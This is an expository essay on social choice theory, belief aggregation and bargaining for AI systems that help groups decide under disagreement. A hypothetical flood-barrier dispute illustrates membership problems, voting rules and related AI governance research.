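# Social choice and bargaining for AI systems that support group decisions under disagreement

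## What an AI system for group decisions has to do

An AI system for group decisions gathers what several people or institutions want and believe, then drafts, recommends or carries out one decision for all of them. The group might be a company board, the users of a shared assistant, or the governments that oversee a powerful AI model. Designers can draw on social choice theory (the study of voting and other ways of turning many inputs into one result), methods for combining probabilities, and bargaining theory. These older theories generally assume that everyone already knows who is in the group.

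In a hypothetical case, a residents' association on a riverside street must decide whether to build a flood barrier and has asked an AI system to help. The founders wrote the association's rules with owners in mind, but many homes now have tenants, who would pay for the barrier through their rent. Some households downstream fear that the barrier will push floodwater onto them. Nobody has settled whether tenants or downstream households have a say. The residents also disagree about how likely a flood is.

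### The barrier in numbers

Our example has three residents. Ada and Ben own houses by the water, and Carla rents one. A *belief* is the probability a person gives to a statement about the world, here that a serious flood will come within ten years. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for that person. Here 100 means a dry home at no extra cost, and 0 means the loss of the home. For simplicity, we assume the barrier always works.

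| | Believed chance of flood | Utility with barrier | Utility without barrier, no flood | Utility without barrier, flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (owner) | 30% | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Ben (owner) | 10% | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Carla (tenant) | 30% | 60 | 100 | 50 |

Carla's figures differ from the owners' because the rent increase would hurt her more than the levy hurts them, and because after a flood she could move out and leave the repairs to her landlord.

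An option's *expected utility* for a person is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the person gives it. For Ada, going without the barrier is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, which is less than the 80 she gets from building it. For Ben, going without it is worth 90, which is more than he gets from building it. Carla gets 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85 without the barrier and 60 with it. A *preference* is a person's ranking of the options, and in the standard model people rank options by expected utility. Ada therefore prefers to build the barrier, while Ben and Carla prefer to go without it.

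An option is *Pareto-optimal* when no alternative is better for one member without being worse for another. Suppose two contractors offer the same wall at the same price, but one would close the riverside path for a year. If some residents use the path and nobody gains from its closure, hiring that contractor is not Pareto-optimal. Building the wall and not building it both pass the test, because Ada loses if the association does not build and Ben loses, by his own estimate of the risk, if it does. The test therefore removes wasteful options but does not settle whether to build. Its result also depends on who counts as a member. If a high wall suits everyone on the street better than a lower wall with an overflow meadow, the meadow plan fails the test. It passes once the households downstream are counted, because it is better for some of them.

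### Why facts and aims need different treatment

Ben and Carla vote the same way for unrelated reasons. Ben has the same utilities as Ada but a different belief about the river, while Carla has the same belief as Ada but different utilities. Suppose a hydrologist surveys the bank and persuades all three that the chance of a flood is 25 percent. Going without the barrier is then worth 75 to Ben, less than the 80 he gets from building it, so he changes sides. For Carla, going without it is worth 87.5 and building it is worth 60, so she still opposes it. She would change sides only if she believed the chance of a flood was above 80 percent, and a survey of this river is unlikely to show that.

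The philosopher Charles Stevenson called these disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, he argued that scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, which may also help resolve disagreements in attitude, but that people who agree on all the facts may still be in conflict. Stevenson also held that attitudes determine which disputed facts are relevant. In the table, for example, whether the chance is 10 or 30 percent decides the matter for the owners but makes no difference to Carla's vote.

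So a system that handles both disagreements alike will mishandle one of them. If it treats Ben's "no" as an aim and looks for a compromise, it makes concessions he would not want if he had seen the survey. If it treats Carla's "no" as a mistake and sends her more flood maps, it pressures someone who has made no error. The system can't tell the two apart from a plain ballot. The MIT thesis *Beyond Majority* argues that several common methods may discard the reasons behind a disagreement, including majority voting, averaging preferences and training a single reward model (the component that scores an AI system's answers during training) on feedback from people who disagree.

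The distinction also determines what a majority vote can be useful for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Nicolas de Condorcet's jury theorem: if voters each have the same better-than-even chance of being right about a factual question, independently of one another, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. The association could ask its members such a question, for example whether the chance of a flood exceeds 20 percent, the point at which building starts to pay for an owner. "Should we build?" is a different sort of question, because Ada and Carla can give opposite answers and each be correct by her own standards.

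Evidence may also arrive too late. Serious floods are rare, the association has to decide this year, and two reasonable people can read the same short record of river levels differently. The group then has to act without resolving a factual disagreement that further study could, in principle, have resolved.

### How the problem reached AI research

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sets out the problem for AI researchers and examines how twenty-nine research directions might help reduce the risk of human extinction. It describes the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, and sorts cases by the number of stakeholders and the number of systems. One person instructing one system is single/single delegation. Several stakeholders instructing one system, as in the riverside street, is multi/single delegation. A stakeholder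 can be a person or an institution, provided the institution is united enough for a system to model it as one human. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets that condition. The question matters in practice because the city's water department could reasonably deal with the association as one party, but a system working for the association itself plainly could not.

Most safety research at the time concerned one user and one system. Critch and Krueger expected this arrangement to be short-lived for any powerful system, because outsiders would want some control over it and its creators might come to disagree about how to use it.

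Critch and Krueger want systems that several parties can share mainly because sharing could ease races between developers. If only one party can control a powerful AI system, competing developers are under some pressure to build one first. If a system can take in the beliefs and values of several users, a developer who comes second need not lose all influence, so the pressure falls. Critch and Krueger argue this from incentives, without measurements, and claim only that sharing would relieve the pressure "somewhat". A developer confident of winning outright still has little reason to share. Critch and Krueger also warn that cooperation between companies can conflict with antitrust law. They give a further argument for joint oversight that does not depend on races. Each of two groups might accept a danger to the public for the sake of its own projects, but both would suffer if things went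 wrong, so both would have reason to argue for public safety. They caution, however, that a larger committee can find it harder to coordinate, and that each member may leave a shared worry to the others.

Two of the research directions correspond to the two situations the association might face after the hydrologist's visit. Direction 23, "moderating human belief disagreements", applies when the members can still be brought closer together. Critch and Krueger compare the task to organising a workshop. Half of the invited guests will come only if it is at a certain secluded venue, and the other half would enjoy the venue but wrongly think it is hard to reach by car. The organiser can keep the venue and mention in the invitation that it is a twenty-minute taxi ride away. If she doesn't know the truth either, she can send the guests who disagree to someone who does. A trusted third party could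 similarly help rival AI developers agree on who would probably win a race between them. The developers might then merge their projects instead of racing, and give the likely winner slightly more influence.

Direction 24, "resolving planning disagreements", applies when moderation has failed. It aims for a plan that all the stakeholders will carry out together although they still differ in beliefs or values. Critch and Krueger's model is a chief executive who finds a course that meets each director's concerns to some degree. They also cite standard company bylaws, which founders accept in advance partly because the bylaws specify how a director can leave. For the association, such a plan might be to lay the foundations now and raise the wall only if the river passes a certain mark within five years. Ada and Ben might both sign, because Ada expects the wall to go up and Ben expects it never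 to be needed. One starting point for this direction is a theorem by Critch and Stuart Russell on plans that are Pareto-optimal according to the members' own differing beliefs. Neighbouring directions concern a committee's privacy from the system it oversees and ways for each stakeholder to control part of that system's operation.

A moderation service that prioritizes agreement over truth can lead a group into shared delusion, and manipulators can also use research on how beliefs change. Planning around disagreement has a slower effect. Critch and Krueger write that if groups can get things done without settling what is true, people may lose the incentive to find out, and their beliefs may become less accurate over time. For example, once Ada and Ben have agreed on the conditional wall, they have less reason to pay for the hydrologist. This seems a good reason to try moderation first whenever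 there is time.

Later in 2020, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) included group decisions in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a wider research agenda on how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. They contrast "vertical" problems, in which a system must serve one clear principal (the party on whose behalf it acts), with "horizontal" ones, in which several principals have preferences that should count. They argue that work on AI alignment had concentrated on vertical problems and given too little attention to bargaining, trust and commitment. They list algorithms for group decision-making among the tools that AI research could supply. In a follow-up to the 2020 report, Critch rated computational social choice, which studies group decisions as problems for algorithms, among the more useful fields for preventing extinction. He called his scores entirely subjective,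 however, and the field's methods far from adequate. He also opposed leaving such questions to future AI systems, because people who have not worked on them could not check the answers. Participants in a later discussion, reported in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *What would success look like?*, wanted trials to begin with low-stakes decisions and move to higher-stakes ones as the tools earned support. A decision about a street's flood barrier would be a reasonable first trial.

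Recent papers have modeled the problem formally, and their models show how much someone has to decide beforehand. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a social choice function, with stakeholders as the voters and the system's possible outputs as the candidates. It observes that many current systems take no input from stakeholders. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives each user of a shared assistant a level of authority, private information and a utility function. The model takes the set of users and each user's weight as given. The paper tests whether the assistant obeys explicit rules of priority and access, and leaves the general problem of combining preferences to future work.

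Even when the members and their preferences are known, somebody must choose the rule for combining those preferences. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) separates the ability to apply a rule from the authority to select it, since established rules can support different decisions from the same individual ratings. In the street example, the barrier wins a vote by two to one after the survey. But it loses by 220 to 237.5 if the three expected utilities are added up, which requires the strong assumption that a point means as much to Carla as to Ada. An AI system can run both procedures, but that ability does not give it the right to choose between them.

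### Three theories and the list of members

In social choice theory, an *aggregation rule* takes each person's votes, preferences, judgments or levels of welfare and returns a collective choice or ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard definition assumes a fixed set of individuals, so majority rule among two people is a different mathematical object from majority rule among three.

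Belief aggregation, or *pooling*, combines the members' probabilities into a probability for the group. Some versions allow for people who cannot name a single figure. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), each individual may hold a set of probabilities, and the group's set must draw on every combination of the individual ones. Here too, someone must first decide whose estimates to include, and that choice affects the answer. A simple average of Ada's and Ben's original estimates is 20 percent, the point at which an owner is indifferent to the barrier. Including Carla's estimate raises the average to about 23 percent, enough for an owner to prefer building it, although nobody has learned anything new about the river.

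The inputs to bargaining theory are the value of each possible agreement to each party and the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets or expects to get if the talks fail. The output is an agreement, such as a wall of a certain height with the cost divided in a certain way. The parties are the people whose consent the deal requires, and the theory takes them as given. Whether a downstream household is a party therefore depends on whether it can hold up the building permit, not on how badly its cellar floods.

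Dafoe and colleagues classify social choice under centralised institutions, where an authority can set the rules, and bargaining under decentralised ones, where participants must agree on terms themselves. The association's chair could call a vote tomorrow. Given the hydrologist's figure, Ada and Ben would outvote Carla two to one. If one downstream household also had a vote and opposed the wall, the result would be a tie.

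## Who counts as a member

In a fuller version of the flood barrier case, each group added to the list of voters reverses the result. Suppose 40 people own homes on the street, 30 people rent there, and 20 households live downstream. Most owners want the barrier, but most tenants do not. Five of the downstream households oppose it because they live on a bend where displaced floodwater would collect. The other fifteen are on higher ground and support the barrier because the only road to their homes runs along the street and floods when the street does.

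| Who votes | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 26 | 14 | Build |
| Owners and tenants | 34 | 36 | Do not build |
| Owners, tenants and downstream households | 49 | 41 | Build |

Everyone's views are the same in every row. A *member* is a person or institution whose inputs the decision must take into account, and people with *standing* are entitled to have their interests or views counted. Someone has to tell an AI system which of these sets of ballots to count, even though it can count any of them without error.

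### Why a vote cannot produce the first list

An obvious suggestion is to let the group vote on its own membership. The argument against this runs as follows:

1. A group decision is democratic only if the group's members had a say in it.
2. Deciding who is a member is itself a group decision.
3. So the members should vote on who is a member.
4. Any vote needs a list of the people who may cast a ballot, and that list already settles who the members are.
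5. If the group votes on that list too, it needs an earlier list, and so on without end.

A group cannot vote on who its members are without first deciding who may vote, so the process either never starts or starts from a list that nobody voted on. Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*, a name that goes back to a 1983 essay by Frederick Whelan.

Suppose everyone in the street example votes on membership based only on whether they want the barrier. If the owners decide whether to admit tenants, the 26 who want the barrier will keep them out. If owners and tenants together decide whether to admit the downstream households, the 36 who oppose the barrier will keep them out. If all 90 vote on whether to exclude the downstream households, the 49 who want the barrier will keep them in. So whichever membership list the association starts with, a vote will probably confirm it.

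We can avoid the argument's conclusion by dropping the first premise for the founding list and accepting that something other than a vote must justify that list. Most real groups do this without much thought. The association's founding document names owners, and a system could follow it. But a tenant can reasonably ask why a document written before she arrived should decide who counts as a member, and answering her requires some principle of inclusion.

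### Affected by the decision, or subject to it

The *all-affected principle* gives a vote to everyone whose interests a decision affects. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended it in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), arguing that familiar criteria such as shared territory or nationality are plausible mainly because people who meet them tend to have interlinked interests. On the street, tenants qualify because their rent would rise, and downstream households because of the water and the road. All 90 vote, and the barrier goes ahead.

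The main objection is that the principle is circular. Whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides, which depends on who votes. If the association rejects the barrier, for example, no displaced water reaches the bend. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any available option might affect. This removes the circularity but makes the list very long. It would include the association's insurer, anyone who drives along the river road, and people who might buy a house there one day. Goodin accepted that the principle, applied strictly, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Where that is impossible, he suggested that a group should accept limits on what it may do to outsiders or compensate those it harms. The association could pay the five households on the bend for any extra flood damage.

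Another reply is to give people votes in proportion to their stakes, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in "Democracy and Proportionality" (2010). The barrier would then pass if each downstream vote counted for more than one fifth of a resident's vote, so the exact weight matters less here. Somebody still has to estimate the stakes, though, and the residents disagree about the chance of a flood.

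The *all-subjected principle* gives a vote to those who must obey the decision. Robert Dahl's version, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), covers all adults subject to a state's laws, except those who are only passing through. In the association, the principle clearly includes owners, who must pay the levy, and excludes downstream households, who don't have to obey its decisions. Whether it includes tenants depends on the association's rules. If Carla has to pay only because of her lease, the association does not bind her. If the rules also require residents to close the flood gates, the association does bind her, so tenants get a vote and the barrier loses by 34 to 36.

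Critics object that the principle leaves out people who suffer serious harm without receiving any orders, such as those outside the association's jurisdiction whose cellars flood. Defenders can reply that such people need protection more than a vote, and that planning permission, courts and compensation can provide it. This reply seems good where those protections work, but if they fail, the five households on the bend have neither a vote nor a remedy, and the all-affected principle looks stronger.

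### Asking people who belongs

Another approach takes people's opinions about who belongs as its input. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who is a J?"*, treated membership this way, with "J" standing for any collective identity. Their examples include the guardianship of Sikh temples, which requires an answer to who is a Sikh. Each of *n* people submits a list of everyone they consider a J, possibly including themselves, and a rule turns the *n* lists into one. Kasher and Rubinstein proposed five conditions for the rule:

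- *Consensus*: if everyone agrees that a person is a J, or that she is not, the rule follows them.
- *Symmetry*: two people who hold matching views, and about whom others hold matching views, get the same result.
- *Monotonicity*: gaining a supporter never costs anyone their membership.
- *Independence*: a person's status depends only on the opinions about that person and on which of the others are Js.
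- *The liberal principle*: if anyone claims to be a J, the group cannot be empty, and if anyone denies being one, the group cannot include everyone.

Kasher and Rubinstein proved that only one rule meets all five conditions. That rule is *self-identification*, under which people are Js if and only if they say so. *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"* (Sung and Dimitrov, 2005) later showed that three of the five conditions are enough. The result is stronger than it looks, because the liberal principle on its own concerns only two extreme cases, an empty group and a group of everyone. But Kasher and Rubinstein described their analysis as a purely logical exercise. Anyone who dislikes self-identification can use the theorem to find which condition they reject.

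*Consent rules* give other people some influence over each person's membership. Samet and Schmeidler (2003) introduced them in *Between liberalism and democracy* as a family of rules that combines majority rule with individual choice. Junker (2022) defines them in *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification* with two quotas, *s* and *t*. A person who claims membership gets it if at least *s* people, including that person, say that he or she belongs. A person who declines membership stays out if at least *t* people, including that person, say that he or she does not belong. Setting both quotas to one gives self-identification.

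Suppose the association asks Ada and two other people, Dev and Len. Dev lives downstream and wants a say. Len lives abroad, owns the home that Carla rents, and wants to avoid the levy.

| | Does Ada belong? | Does Dev belong? | Does Len belong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's opinion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dev's opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Len's opinion | Yes | No | No |

Under self-identification the members are Ada and Dev. Now set both quotas to two. Dev has only his own support, so he is out. Len has only his own opinion against him, so he is in, whether he likes it or not. The quotas can also differ:

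| Support needed to join (*s*) | Agreement needed to stay out (*t*) | Members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ada, Dev |
| 2 | 1 | Ada |
| 1 | 2 | Ada, Dev, Len |
| 2 | 2 | Ada, Len |

The same opinions therefore produce four different lists. Which quotas make sense depends on what membership involves. A group has reason to require newcomers to have some support if membership mainly gives them a benefit, such as a vote. If membership mainly brings a cost, such as the levy, and everyone can leave at will, people like Len can benefit from the barrier without paying for it.

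Junker limits the sum of the quotas, *s* + *t*, to at most *n* + 2, which is five for a group of three. Above that limit, a person can be in a position where she joins only if she says she doesn't belong. With both quotas set to three, this happens to anyone with one supporter and one opponent. If she claims membership, only two people, including her, say she belongs, which is one too few, so she is out. If she declines it, only two say she doesn't belong, so she is in.

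In a 1998 working paper, Samet and Schmeidler studied rules with a single quota for joining and staying out. They proved that these are the only rules that meet four conditions: monotonicity, symmetry, a stricter form of independence in which only opinions about the person matter, and *duality*, which requires the same result whether people are asked who belongs or who does not. The quota can run from one up to *n*/2 + 1. With three people and a quota of two, the rule is ordinary majority voting. Larger groups allow more quotas between one and a majority. Among the 90 households, a quota of ten would let Dev join if nine others backed him, much as candidates for office need a certain number of signatures.

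The wording of the membership question can also change the result. Suppose a member is someone who lives on the street and pays towards the barrier, and three people judge a neighbour who spends half the year abroad. One thinks he does both, one thinks he only lives there, and one thinks he only pays. He passes each requirement by two to one if the association asks about them separately, but fails by two to one if it asks a single question about both. Miller, in *Separation of Decisions in Group Identification*, studied conditions that prevent this discrepancy. He found that self-identification is the only rule that meets them, treats people alike and doesn't ignore their opinions altogether.

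The results are less encouraging when the group must leave someone out. Kasher and Rubinstein also considered rules that must always select some people but not everyone, when each person's list also names some people but not everyone. Majority voting can violate this requirement. If Ada lists herself and Ben, Ben lists himself and Carla, and Carla lists herself and Ada, each has two votes and all three are included. Under this requirement, the only rules that satisfy consensus and the stricter form of independence are dictatorships, in which one person's list always prevails. A group can avoid dictatorship by dropping independence. Samet and Schmeidler note that independence is unreasonable for a committee of fixed size, where candidates have to be compared with one another.

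Samet and Schmeidler examined the apparent circularity of a group that defines itself. One of their conditions for self-determination is that, once a rule has picked out the members, the result would stay the same if non-members changed their opinions about those members. Together with monotonicity, duality and independence, this condition again leaves only self-identification, so a group's right to define itself reduces to each individual's right to say whether she belongs to it. But none of these rules solves the boundary problem, because they all start from a fixed set of people whose opinions count. If the association had asked only Ada and Len, it would never have seen Dev's claim to membership. An organiser can also change the result by adding people to the set. With both quotas at two, recruiting one more person who supports Dev is enough to get him in, and false identities would make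 such recruits easy to add.

Membership can also be partial. According to *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026), Cho and Park (2018) extended consent rules to fractional memberships. Such a rule could give downstream households the partial votes implied by the stakes argument.

### Institutions as members

Some members may be institutions, such as a property company that owns several of the homes or an association of the downstream households. The first practical question is who may speak for them. A company normally has a director with legal authority to commit it. The downstream association might have only a chairperson, whose single "yes" would hide the views of the five households on the bend. A system should therefore at least record whether a spokesperson is reporting a vote, a mandate or a personal opinion.

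The second question is how much an institution's vote should weigh. Suppose owners and tenants each send one delegate, who votes with that group's majority. With one vote per delegate, the result is a tie. If each delegate instead carries one vote per person represented, the barrier wins by 40 to 30, although the people oppose it by 36 to 34. This is because the weighted count includes the 14 owners who voted against the barrier as supporters and the eight tenants who voted for it as opponents.

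In "The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting" (1946), Lionel Penrose proposed a rule for how much voting power to give delegates who represent groups of different sizes. He wanted every individual to have the same chance of affecting the final result. He assumed that people vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. In a group of *N* people, one person's vote then matters only if the others are evenly split, which happens with a probability of about √(2/(π*N*)). This is about 8 percent for a group of 100 and about 4 percent for a group of 400. A person in the larger group has half the influence over their delegate, so that delegate should have twice the power, even though the group is four times as large. In general, a delegate's power should be proportional to the square root of the group's size.

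For the 40 owners, 30 tenants and 20 downstream households, the square roots are about 6.3, 5.5 and 4.5. If the association uses these as voting weights, any two delegates can outvote the third, so all three have equal power. A downstream household then has about 1.4 times the influence of an owner. Penrose's rule concerns power, and voting weights usually approximate power well only when there are many delegates and none dominates.

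The assumption of independent votes is a more serious weakness. Tenants on one street face the same rent increase and tend to vote together, so an even split is much less likely than the formula suggests. Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested the assumption on American and European elections in "Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work" (2004). They found that the chance of casting a decisive vote fell roughly in proportion to the number of voters rather than to its square root, which favours giving delegates power in proportion to the size of their groups. Either way, groups may gain by splitting or merging, a problem that also arises in bargaining.

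### What designers must settle before any method runs

In "Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence" (2020), Seth Baum argued that designers can't avoid these choices by having an AI system work out for itself what people want, as some researchers had hoped. He was criticizing proposals such as *coherent extrapolated volition*, which holds that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Baum argued that society has no single combined view for a system to discover, and that designers must first make three sets of decisions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them).

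In the barrier case, standing, measurement and aggregation each change the outcome. The result is 34 to 36 or 49 to 41, depending on who has standing. Measurement matters because Ben's answer depends on whether the system asks him before or after the hydrologist's survey, and aggregation matters because a vote and a sum of expected utilities then give opposite results.

Designers cannot leave the choice of members entirely to the system, because it can judge one list better than another only by some standard, and someone has to supply that standard. Asking it to pick the list that most people would endorse, for instance, already requires a view about which people. Designers can build in a way to revise the list later, which makes an early mistake less serious, but they must then decide who may revise it. Baum also observed that designers who avoid social choice methods and write the system's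 ethical principles directly must still decide whether future generations count, or the AI itself. A group planning a barrier to last fifty years faces the question of future generations on a small scale.

Recent work on democratic control of AI mostly leaves open who counts as a member. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* defines stakeholders as all affected actors, which can mean the general public. It allows advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators to represent people who lack technical knowledge, but leaves other institutions to find and empower marginalised stakeholders. It also suggests that some groups might deserve more weight than others at different stages of development, and that a deliberative council advised by experts could set those weights. This division of labour is sensible, but someone would still have to choose the council's members.

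LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom. He counts developers, companies, users and people the system merely affects as potential principals. Serving one group well can mean failing another. His example is predictive policing, where the most affected communities have the least opportunity to correct the system. LaCroix concludes that institutions must manage such conflicts continuously and let affected communities contest decisions. He offers no rule for who counts as a member, and on his view we should probably not expect a permanent one.

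Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine why affected people should have a say at all. Reasonable people disagree about what an AI system ought to do, so nobody can justify its rules just by showing that they are correct. Democratic approaches try to supply a political justification instead. Steingrüber and Baum consider two moral objections to letting ethical experts set the rules. The first is that this gives some people illegitimate authority over others, and the second is that it lets some people coerce others illegitimately. They find the second more promising, but it succeeds only if a system's rules can really coerce its users, that coercion is illegitimate, a democratic process can justify it, and expert rule cannot prevent it.

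If coercion is the reason for a vote, the natural voters are the people whose conduct the system constrains, which is close to the all-subjected principle. This reasoning gives weaker support to including everyone the system affects, even though Steingrüber and Kevin Baum use that broader group as their example of a democratic approach.

### Choosing members by lot

When a list is too long for everyone to take part, organisers can draw a smaller group at random. This method, called *sortition*, prevents organisers from choosing their friends and gives people with little time or influence a better chance of taking part than an open meeting does. Organisers can also balance the draw by age, housing or other characteristics. On the street, a panel of nine could include four owners, three tenants and two downstream households, roughly in line with their numbers. But the association must decide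 that tenants and downstream households are eligible before it can draw any of them.

A small panel is also a poor substitute for a vote. If the association drew nine of the 90 members at random and nobody changed their mind, a majority of the panel would oppose the barrier about 39 percent of the time, even though 49 of the 90 support it. The argument for a panel is that its members get time to learn and discuss, after which they may well change their minds.

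Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes how the London borough combined open participation with a random draw in a consultation on adult social care. The consultation ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and was the first trial of Waves, a model led by the think tank Demos that uses digital tools to involve more people in local decisions. Anyone aged 16 or over who lived in the borough could say online what would matter most to them if they or someone they loved needed care. More than 1,200 did so, and nearly 800 of them volunteered to take part further. The Sortition Foundation, which organises such draws, selected 50 of these volunteers to be broadly representative of the borough, and 41 took part in three online sessions. After another open round with more than 550 residents, 30 of the 41 returned to write a set of expectations for the council and others.

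Each stage narrowed the group. Women made up 67 percent of the first round. The draw could correct for known imbalances like this, but it could not select residents who had never answered or volunteered. After eleven people dropped out, the share of Asian members fell from 17 to 13 percent, and the share of members who owned their homes outright rose from 14 to 17 percent. Camden Council chose not to replace them because newcomers would have missed the earlier briefings. It paid panel members the London Living Wage, which presumably reduced the number who dropped out.

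Because membership depended on residence, a care worker who commuted from another borough could not join the panel, although the panel wrote expectations for the care workforce. Most first-round participants had never drawn on care. The council wanted such people to take part because almost anyone may need care one day. This reasoning resembles Goodin's case for counting everyone a decision might affect. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) reports that these participants' priorities closely matched what people with experience of care had said in earlier work. That is the council's own assessment, but it suggests that including a broad range of residents did not sideline the concerns of those most directly affected.

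In Camden, institutions could comment but not vote. Council staff met voluntary organisations separately and turned their comments into questions for the panel to consider. The panel set its own consensus threshold at 73 percent, and its final expectations received between 83 and 97 percent support.

The digital tools contributed less than the organisers had hoped. One platform could predict how participants would vote on ideas they had not seen, but the council did not use the predictions because of unresolved technical questions. Another tool was meant to run small discussions without human facilitators, but the council found that the tool still needed some manual facilitation. For the final sessions the panel used ordinary video calls. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, an organiser reports that between 83 and 93 percent of participants felt able to share their views in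 the discussions they ran themselves. But quieter people often stayed silent, and one participant said that two others "hardly said a word".

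## Voting rules when the list of members is uncertain

Suppose the association collects ballots from all 90 voters before it has decided whether tenants and downstream households are members. An AI system can count the ballots under each possible membership list and check whether the membership dispute affects the result. The answer depends partly on the voting rule.

The case for simple majority is strong when there are only two options, such as building the barrier or not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule with four properties. It works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and ensures that an option that was winning or tied wins if it gains votes. There are several ways to extend majority rule to three or more options, and they can pick different winners.

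### Choosing between three options

Imagine that a panel of nine ranks a high wall, a lower wall with an overflow meadow, and no barrier.

| Panel members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four owners | Wall | Meadow | No barrier |
| Three tenants | No barrier | Meadow | Wall |
| Two downstream households | Meadow | No barrier | Wall |

*Plurality* counts only first choices, so the wall wins with four votes. But five of the nine rank the wall last, so it would lose a head-to-head vote against either alternative.

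The *Borda count* gives points by rank, here two for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third. The meadow wins with 11 points, while the wall and the no-barrier option get eight each.

*Condorcet methods* compare the options two at a time and choose the one that beats all the others, called the Condorcet winner, if there is one. The meadow beats the wall by five to four and no barrier by six to three, so it wins here too. The Borda count doesn't always choose the Condorcet winner. If five people rank the wall first and the meadow second, and the other four rank the meadow first and the wall last, the wall is the Condorcet winner, but the meadow wins the Borda count by 13 points to 10.

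Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose our three residents rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Wall | Meadow | No barrier |
| Ben | Meadow | No barrier | Wall |
| Carla | No barrier | Wall | Meadow |

The residents vote two to one for the wall over the meadow, for the meadow over no barrier, and for no barrier over the wall. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then a second vote between the winner and the third, whichever option she saves for last will win.

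### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting five conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Ordering*: the result ranks all the options, without cycles.
- *The weak Pareto principle*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
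- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when two or more people rank three or more options. Pairwise majority voting fails only the ordering condition, as the cycle shows, and the Borda count fails only independence. In a Borda example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 15 people rank four options, and *z* beats *x* by 52 points to 51. One person then rearranges her ballot without changing the order of *x* and *z*, and *x* beats *z* by 52 to 51.

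One way around the theorem is to give up universal domain. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie on a line, such as possible heights for a wall, and each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles cannot occur with such preferences, and that the median voter's favourite beats every other option when the number of voters is odd. Experiments with deliberative polls suggest that discussion can make preferences more single-peaked, although the evidence is limited.

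Single-peaked preferences also limit how much a membership dispute can change the outcome. Suppose seven undisputed members favour walls of 0, 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 2 and 3 metres. The median is 1.5. If two more people join, the median must lie between 1 and 2 metres, whatever heights they favour. The association could therefore start planning before it decides whether they are members.

Another way is to give up independence, as plurality and the Borda count do. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, notes that the Borda count still meets a weaker version, in which the group's ranking of two options may also depend on how many options each person places between them. The rule could also use more information than rankings. Amartya Sen argued for comparing welfare between people, as we do when we add up Ada's, Ben's and Carla's expected utilities.

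Relaxing Arrow's ordering condition helps less than one might expect. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if strict preference must be transitive but indifference need not be, the rules that meet Arrow's other conditions are oligarchies, in which each member of some fixed set has a veto. Few people would give up the weak Pareto principle, except perhaps when a unanimous preference rests on contradictory beliefs.

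### Results that hold whoever belongs

In *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (2005), Konczak and Lang studied elections in which voters have ranked only some of the options. They called an option a *possible winner* if it wins under at least one way of completing the rankings, and a *necessary winner* if it wins under all of them. The same idea works for uncertain membership if the system considers every way of settling the disputes over who is a member, instead of every way of completing the rankings.

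On the street, everyone agrees that owners are members. If the association must admit or exclude tenants as a group, and likewise downstream households, there are four possible membership lists. The barrier loses if the members are owners and tenants. It wins with owners alone, with owners and downstream households (by 41 to 19), and with all three groups. Building and not building are therefore both possible winners, and neither is a necessary winner. The system should report this and add that the barrier fails only if the association admits tenants but not downstream households, so that the residents know which dispute they have to settle.

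Disputes about individuals often matter less. Suppose the association admits all three groups, but some people's addresses are in doubt. In the worst case for the barrier, all the supporters whose addresses are in doubt are ineligible and all such opponents are eligible. The barrier leads by 49 votes to 41, so it is a necessary winner as long as no more than seven of its supporters are in doubt.

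Which options are possible or necessary winners also depends on the voting rule. These are the panel's results under each list:

| Who votes | Plurality | Borda count | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Wall | Wall | Wall |
| Owners and tenants | Wall | Wall | Wall |
| Owners and downstream households | Wall | Tie between wall and meadow | Wall |
| Everyone | Wall | Meadow | Meadow |

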